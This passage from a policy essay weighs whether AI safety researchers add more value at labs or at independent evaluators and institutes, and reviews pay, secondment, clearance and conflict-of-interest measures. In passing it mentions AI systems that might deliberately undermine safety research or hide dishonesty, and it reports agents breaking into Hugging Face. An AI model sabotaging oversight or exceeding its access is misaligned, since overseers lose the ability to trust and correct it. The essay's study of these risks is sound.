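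Under that assumption, a researcher who moves from a team of 100 to a team of 600 takes about 1/100 of a unit of value from the first and adds about 1/600 to the second. The move increases total value only if the larger team's work deserves more than six times the weight of the smaller team's. That weighting might be reasonable, for instance because the larger team works on the models that millions of people will use.

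The threshold changes if the teams can replace people. With Ana's numbers, the smaller team loses 0.58 of a researcher and the larger team gains 0.1, so the larger team's work would need about 35 times the weight of the smaller team's. If the lab could also hire Ben, about 3.5 times would be enough.

Labs' actual safety teams may be much smaller than 600. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic, close to AISI's technical staff of just over 100, so a researcher has little reason under the logarithmic rule to prefer one to the other. For somebody leaving METR, which had about 30 technical staff in 2025, Anthropic's work would need about four times the weight of METR's to justify the move. Anthropic says it has many more safety staff than Glass.ai found. If so, the threshold is higher.

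The same reasoning supports Shlegeris and Xu. A researcher choosing between a lab with 200 safety staff and one with 10 would add about 20 times as much on the smaller team if both companies posed equal risks and listened to her equally. But the reckless company probably wouldn't listen to her as much.

The logarithm is a convenient guess. A large team may have built tools that make each new member more productive than she would be in a small one. The rule also assumes that each team's work is separate, which is often false in AI safety.

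### When each side needs the other

Suppose the public can rely on a lab's safety work only after an outsider has checked it, and one outsider can check the work of six insiders. Then 100 outsiders can check the work of 600 insiders. If one outsider joins the lab, the remaining 99 can check the work of only 594 people, so the public can rely on less safety work even though the lab does more. Giving the lab's work more weight would not change that result. But if there were 200 outsiders, one could join the lab and the others could still check everything, so the public could rely on more safety work.

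The ratio of six is invented, and nobody knows the real one. But each side does need the other. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report as an outside reader and caught a flaw that the company's own staff had missed or accepted. Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a survey question as a "no". METR also thought readers could learn little about the overall risk from the survey.

Outside evaluators also depend on people inside the labs. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff for its autumn investigation of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR thought knew more about measuring the speed-up than anyone else at the company, met its team often, collected data and commented on the analysis. If they had worked at METR instead, it would have gained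 two excellent evaluators but had less help understanding Anthropic's data.

Research and campaigning can also depend on each other. Carlsmith thinks governments should be able to restrain AI development, partly to give researchers time to learn how to make advanced AI safe. A five-year pause would achieve much less if nobody made progress on safety during it, and a good safety technique may come too late if the labs never slow down.

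Small teams face a harder limit, because some jobs need a minimum number of people. If a test of hacking skills needs four specialists, a team of four that loses one cannot run the test until it finds a replacement. If that takes six months and labs release a new model every three, the team misses two models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 contributors to METR's November assessment of public models. METR had around 35 employees in September, so a few resignations could have delayed that work.

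### What would settle the disagreement?

The most important missing fact is how easily outside groups can replace staff. AISI does not publish how long this takes, but METR has been more open about its difficulties. In September its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having plenty of money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, and donors had committed about $71 million over six months, enough to pay about 140 people the top salary for a year if METR spent it on nothing else.

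Barnes was describing new posts, but replacements would come from the same pool of candidates. If METR had only a 0.3 chance of replacing a senior researcher, again with somebody 0.6 as productive, it would lose 0.82 of a researcher with each departure instead of 0.58. A group with a 0.9 chance of hiring someone just as good would lose 0.1. Junior posts may well be closer to the second case.

Where the labs recruit also matters. In an online discussion, someone who hires for METR named 30 people at Anthropic with several years' experience of technical safety work. Of these, 21 had worked on safety at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and 9 had come from universities or non-profits. The list was an outsider's recollection and probably contained a couple of mistakes. If it is roughly representative, Anthropic has taken most of its experienced safety staff from rival labs. Losing nine experienced people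 would still be a large loss for groups of 20 or 30 people.

METR also takes people from other organizations. The same person said that only two or three of its staff had come from full-time technical safety jobs. A critic named more than a dozen who had been around the field for years, and the reply was that most of them had never had such a job. The two sides were using different definitions of who counts as coming from the field. A policy adviser or grant-maker who leaves a funder for METR creates a gap there, even though no technical team has lost anybody.

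Nobody has measured how many people enter AI safety because the labs pay so well. Rising interest in computer science doctorates suggests that salaries attract people to AI, but that doesn't show that they go into safety or would accept a government salary. In Ana's example, her move would have to draw about one extra newcomer, 0.6 times as productive as she is, into a job outside the labs to make up for the institute's loss. A newcomer drawn by the money who joined a lab would not help the institute.

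Outsiders also don't know how much of the labs' safety research is published, because they see only the published part. The share matters a great deal because a technique can protect other companies' models only if it is published. Under his terms at Anthropic, Carlsmith needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do the public writing he wanted to do.

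METR's investigation of Anthropic shows how much a company may hold back, but it is a poor guide to how much safety research the labs hide. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had removed material, but not what it was. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Those reasons apply to methods that speed up Anthropic's research, but they are much weaker for a technique that makes models safer without making them more capable.

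### Does AI that does research change the answer?

All these calculations assume that researchers are the scarce resource. If AI systems do more of the research, computing power and access to the best models could matter more than people, and the labs have most of both.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true speedup could plausibly be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that about 80% of the acceleration probably came from using AI, a share METR considered very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

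Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, and 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher, partly because it included unreleased models. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because one person's extra output doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

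People are still doing the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

These figures come mostly from tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and none of them measures safety research. It is much harder to check whether a new training method has made a model honest or just better at hiding its dishonesty. Carlsmith fears that people will struggle to judge the safety research that AI systems produce, and that the systems might deliberately undermine it. If so, AI will increase the demand for researchers who can tell good work from bad, who are already scarce.

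AI tools could make Ana harder to replace. If they help her more than they help Cara, as the managers MATS interviewed would expect, and Cara's output falls from 0.6 to 0.4 of Ana's, the institute's loss rises from 0.58 to 0.72. If the tools instead helped beginners catch up, and Cara's output reached 0.9 of Ana's, the loss would fall to 0.37. The effect may differ between routine testing, which AI can often do, and deciding what to test.

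Cost still limits what AI can do alone. In the summer METR compared AI systems with volunteers who compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 worth of time, for each 1% improvement. METR then calculated the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement, and called it the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Above those budgets, people achieved more for the same money. The estimate of human effort was very uncertain, and newer models may do better, but AI was not a cheap substitute for an experienced researcher on a large project.

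Lab researchers have better AI help than outsiders. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were mostly unreleased. Suppose those models multiplied Ana's output at the lab by four, while public models multiplied everyone's output at the institute by two. If Ben left the field, Ana's move would reduce the field's output by 0.76 of an unassisted researcher's, compared with 0.48 without AI. If the lab hired both, the field would gain 2.84 instead of 0.42. Either way, the institute would lose 1.16. Unequal access to AI therefore strengthens the argument for working at a lab that is short of people, but the loss of outside scrutiny also doubles.

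METR found no evidence that a shortage of computing power would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic has far more computing power than any independent group. Even excellent staff at an evaluator with too little could wait days for experiments to finish. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts free model access and tokens, the units in which companies charge for using their models. This means the companies METR tests supply some of the resources it needs to test them.

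Faster progress also means more work for evaluators. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, probably two of them during METR's 11-week investigation. An evaluator that spent 11 weeks on each model would have needed three teams to keep up with Anthropic alone, or AI tools it trusted to do much of the testing. METR was short of researchers before the investigation ended.

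## How can institutes and independent groups hire and keep people?

METR had plenty of money in September but still couldn't find enough researchers, so bigger budgets alone won't solve the problem. Governments and non-profits have tried special pay, borrowed staff, faster hiring and training for newcomers. Several of these measures bring lab employees or lab money closer to the people who check the labs.

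### Paying outside the normal scales

AISI uses its technical allowance to pay researchers more than the civil service scale permits. It also places research jobs outside the pay framework for government digital staff, on the grounds that the jobs need deep expertise in frontier AI safety, according to an advert copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. In that advert, the allowance made up £76,230 of the £145,000 salary at Level 7. The allowance doesn't count towards a pension, which saves the government over £20,000 a year on each person at that level.

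The arrangement helped AISI grow, but it has not settled what to pay senior people. DSIT's 2026 advert *Chief Research Officer* offered £230,000 plus £66,631 towards a pension. That contribution is 28.97% of the full salary, so the salary probably includes no allowance. The post pays at least £67,500 more than the AISI director's job, and its total package is above the bottom of Anthropic's salary range for alignment researchers in London. When AISI advertised for someone to lead its work on pay, it listed progress on "senior pay and technical allowance issues" as a sign of success.

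In the United States, federal pay scales top out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, and most officials can't earn even $200,000. Congress has let the Securities and Exchange Commission and the main banking regulators set their own pay, above the ordinary scale. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested another route in *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Most American national laboratories employ their scientists through a contractor, so the federal scales don't apply to them.

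Higher pay probably makes testers a little more independent, since those who earn more have less reason to please a future employer. But paying 50 people an extra $100,000 each would cost $5 million a year, half of CAISSI's budget.

### A larger American institute

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House committee in July that the institute needed more resources to attract talented people for "tours of duty". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that a bill before the House would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought it needed closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know the right figure.

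In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended a budget of at least $84 million a year, a sum it had earlier suggested for a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 a person, close to the roughly $440,000 that Britain's AISI spends, which suggests the budget is realistic if 184 suitable people could be found.

IFP thinks the institute's autonomy matters more than its size. It wants the institute to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official and to place its own staff inside the labs. It would also let the institute pay labs for priority safety work, for example by subsidising computing power for their alignment teams.

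Staff inside a lab would learn about research projects and unreleased models that outside testers might never hear of. They would also face the pressures that Carmen Segarra described at Goldman Sachs. The contracts worry me less than contracts for commercial products would, but an institute that had paid for a lab's safety method would still have a reason to report that it worked.

An institute in direct contact with the White House could warn officials quickly, but officials could also use that contact to give it instructions. IFP made its proposal before the reports that White House officials wanted closer control of CAISI, so a legal right to publish would now be a sensible condition.

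### Borrowing people from companies

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, announced the US Tech Force in December 2025. The program aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, for one or two years. Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech* that they earn $150,000 to $200,000. OPM also hoped to borrow about 100 experienced managers from partner companies, which include OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

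The managers take unpaid leave but remain employees of their companies, so their shares keep vesting. OPM called the possible loss of those shares an "existential challenge" for the programme. An engineer with $400,000 of unvested shares that vest evenly over four years would lose them all if she resigned to join the government. That is more than the $390,000 she would earn in two years at a federal salary of $195,000. If she took two years of leave instead, $200,000 of the shares would vest during that time, and the rest would keep vesting if she went back.

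American law forbids outsiders from paying officials for their government work. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that participants' shares could keep vesting because the company had awarded the shares for earlier work. It advised companies to make any discretionary awards before choosing whom to nominate, and warned that new awards during government service could break the law. It also assumed that participants would stay out of every matter affecting their company. The opinion used a large listed company as its example and did not consider the complications of start-up shares, so it fits Microsoft better than OpenAI.

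Tech Force has recruited slowly. About 200 people had accepted jobs by May 2026, but only about 10 had started, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. At least 15 company managers were waiting for placements. In November the total was about 500, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). The government has lost more than 16,500 people from IT jobs since Trump returned to office, so the programme has replaced about 3% of them.

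More than 10,000 people applied, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the shortfall. *US Tech Force*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, had warned that OPM would choose candidates but other agencies would have to hire and pay them. An earlier fellowship worked in a similar way, and about half of its finalists over ten years never got a federal job.

Most Tech Force recruits modernise old government systems, so the programme shows how borrowing staff works rather than how to find AI testers. Critics' concerns about conflicts of interest would apply even more strongly to testers. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026) that advising on AI while holding AI shares would have been "a no-go" in that White House. *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector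 workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, would not rule out conflicts of interest.

The watchdog group CREW asked OPM's inspector general to investigate whether Kupor himself had promoted a Tech Force partner in which he had a financial interest (*Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor’s financial conflicts of interest*, 2026). The allegation is unproven, but recusals only work if the officials who enforce them take them seriously.

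AISI also uses temporary staff. In 2024 it advertised loans and secondments of 12 to 24 months, and the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists research engineers and a chief information security officer on 24-month appointments. Short terms make a government job easier to accept, but they send testers back to the job market sooner. Someone on a two-year contract may start looking for her next job after 18 months, while still testing the models of likely employers.

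### Hiring and clearing people faster

Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days. The Tech Force uses a special route that lets agencies skip formally ranking applicants. CAISI, the American institute, has used another for jobs with a severe shortage of candidates, such as *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*. But LawAI found that expedited routes routinely take three to six months.

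Security clearance can take longer. In the United States, only citizens can get a clearance, and access to the most sensitive material can take more than a year. The AI Security Institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, but its usual clearances require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who arrives from Canada could therefore test a model's hacking ability long before she could read intelligence about who might misuse it.

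LawAI recommends interim clearances, which let people start work after an initial check raises no concerns. They cost little and can save months, but an agency might show secrets to somebody who later fails the full check. Faster hiring also makes it easier for politicians to appoint their friends, which is why Britain's Civil Service Commission limited the number of people AISI could hire outside open competition. Collin Burns was at CAISI for only four days, which suggests that an institute can also lose a good candidate by rushing an appointment.

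### A reserve for emergencies

LawAI proposes a national AI reserve corps for crises such as an AI agent spreading across computer networks or a hostile group using a model to make a biological weapon. The government would vet and clear experts in advance and train them together. In an emergency, they would work for the government briefly as special government employees, a legal category for people who serve no more than 130 days a year. Their pay and job protection would be similar to those of military reservists.

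Agencies' existing methods for bringing in outside staff don't suit an emergency. One lets agencies borrow staff from universities and non-profits and share the cost, but it excludes companies. Another lets them hire consultants, who aren't allowed to do the work of regular employees.

A reserve should be much cheaper than a permanent staff. If 200 reservists trained for ten days a year at $750 a day, their pay would come to $1.5 million a year. Employing 200 people full time at $195,000 each would cost $39 million. The government would also have to pay for the reservists' clearances and administration, and they wouldn't test models between crises.

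The plan is weakest when a crisis begins inside a lab. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the people who knew most about them worked for OpenAI. An OpenAI reservist with shares could not have worked on the government's response without a waiver, and the company would have wanted her to keep working there. Anthropic's reservists could have helped, but their shares might have risen after a harsh finding about a rival. The government would probably have turned to universities and non-profits, which would find it hardest to lend people.

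### Training newcomers

O'Brien and colleagues recommended targeted talent programmes to ease the skills shortage. An institute that ran its own fellowship could watch candidates work before the labs made them offers. If AISI took 20 fellows for three months at the bottom of its pay scale, £65,000 a year, their pay would total £325,000. If it kept 35% of them, roughly the share that Anthropic says it keeps, it would gain seven recruits for about £46,000 each. Supervising the fellows would be harder than paying them. If each group of four took up a day a week of a senior researcher's time, the programme would need the equivalent of one full-time senior researcher throughout.

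Governments can also pay for people's training in return for service. The American CyberCorps programme pays for students' cybersecurity degrees if they then work in government for as long as they held the scholarship. Those who don't must repay the money. The federal hiring freeze in 2025 left some graduates struggling to find the jobs they had promised to take, so a scheme like this needs the government to be willing to hire.

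The choice of mentors affects how independent new safety researchers are. Those who learn from lab staff are likely to pick up the labs' view of which problems matter, and their best references will come from people at the labs.

### Computing power, model access and research grants

Public computing power lets academics run experiments without asking a company for help. Britain spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 AI chips. That is a large sum for a university, but only about 4% of what Anthropic spent on computing power in 2025. IFP says barely 50 people worldwide research how to verify the way others use their AI chips. A single rack of hardware for this work can cost over $3 million, and IFP wants government, industry and charities to share the equipment.

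O'Brien and colleagues also recommended subsidised access to frontier models, citing an American pilot that shares AI resources with researchers. Companies contribute to that pilot, so researchers still depend on them. A legal right to access would reduce that dependence more. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses. A right like this would cost taxpayers little and make institute jobs more attractive, because testers could publish a harsh report without fearing that the company would cut off their access.

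Grants let an institute use people it can't hire. In its *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024), AISI said it wanted to draw on researchers in universities, industry labs and civil society to help society manage the changes AI might bring. The £27 million that AISI and its partners later awarded for alignment is enough to pay about 160 Level 7 researchers for a year. Grants leave researchers where they are, so universities and non-profits don't lose team leaders. But an academic who relies on AISI's money may hesitate to criticise AISI.

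### Donations from lab staff

Lab employees can also give money to independent groups. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that its staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. Not all of this will go to AI safety. But if holders of Anthropic's options gave independent groups 1% of the $73 billion in gains that had vested by September, that would be $730 million, about ten times what donors had committed to METR over six months.

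Money on that scale could fund new groups, pay salaries closer to the labs' and let small organisations buy computing power. It would do less for a group like METR, which is mainly short of people. It could make hiring harder if several rich non-profits began bidding for the same few research leads.

Relying on donors who hold lab shares would also give independent groups a stake in the companies they study. Anthropic's shares fell by about a fifth in their first two days of trading, and a gift of those shares that a group was waiting for would have lost the same proportion of its value. If an evaluator's report caused such a fall, the evaluator's donors would have less to give. This could influence the evaluator's managers even if no donor threatened them, because they can foresee the loss themselves.

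Some lab staff will support their employer's critics, as Jacob Coxon has promised to do with his OpenAI shares. Others may prefer to fund groups whose views they already share, which would direct more money to research than to campaigns to stop AI development. When a lab matches an employee's donation, the match is company money even though the employee chooses where it goes, so a group that refuses payments from labs should probably refuse the match too.

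Groups can reduce the dependence by selling donated shares immediately and limiting how much of their income comes from any one lab's staff. Donors could also pay into a common fund whose trustees own no AI shares, though those who want to choose their own causes may not like this. Gujarat's pollution auditors became more honest under a system that included a common fund.

### Shares and waiting periods

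The strictest rules for protecting independence would deter many of the people an institute most needs. They would make every tester sell her lab shares before she joins and ban her from working at a lab for a year after she leaves.

A researcher who could earn £260,000 a year at Anthropic but spends two years at AISI on £105,000 gives up £310,000 in salary. If she then had to wait a year before joining a lab, and earned £105,000 somewhere else in the meantime, she would give up another £155,000. The wait would be even more costly for someone who thinks labs will need her for only a few more years. The public would benefit because she would have less reason as a tester to favour a future employer, and her knowledge of confidential tests would be a year out of date when she joined a lab.

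The Tech Force requires much less of recruits, who keep their shares and stay out of matters affecting their company. That can work for an engineer updating a housing department's software, but it works badly at an institute that tests only a handful of companies. A tester on leave from OpenAI could not examine OpenAI's models, which she knows best, or help write a report comparing them with Anthropic's. She could test Anthropic's models on their own, but she would be judging a rival of the company she planned to return to.

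UKRI, a British research funder, has a broader rule. Its *Managing conflicts of interest of EPSRC-seconded staff* keeps seconded staff out of funding decisions in their whole area of expertise, although they may check that the wording of a funding call is clear. This addresses loyalty to a field as well as to an employer. A research council can do this because other staff can make the decisions. An AI institute could not apply the same rule to its testers, because it would exclude them from the work they were hired to do.

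Another way to ease the conflict would be a paid waiting period. For six months, the institute would keep paying a leaver who had tested her new employer's models, and she would work for neither side. At a salary of £105,000 a year, that would cost £52,500 per person. Fifteen such departures a year would cost about £790,000, a little over 1% of AISI's budget. The researcher would still earn £77,500 less than if she had started at Anthropic immediately, so the wait would deter some people, but far fewer than an unpaid year would.

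Credit-rating agencies have a way to address conflicts of interest without burdening the analyst who leaves. When an analyst joins a company she recently rated, American law requires her old agency to review whether the conflict influenced her work and, if necessary, revise the rating. An AI institute could similarly ask another tester to repeat some of a departing tester's tests on her new employer's models. Testers tempted to go easy on a possible future employer would know that a colleague might check their work as soon as they left.

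The best combination for testers is probably a short paid wait, a review of past work and an early sale of shares with the tax on any gain postponed. Engineers who build an institute's software but don't judge models could keep their shares and stay out of decisions about their company. No government has tried this combination on AI testers. Reviewers also can't repeat a test that a tester chose not to run, though an institute could compare how many hours she spent on each company's models.
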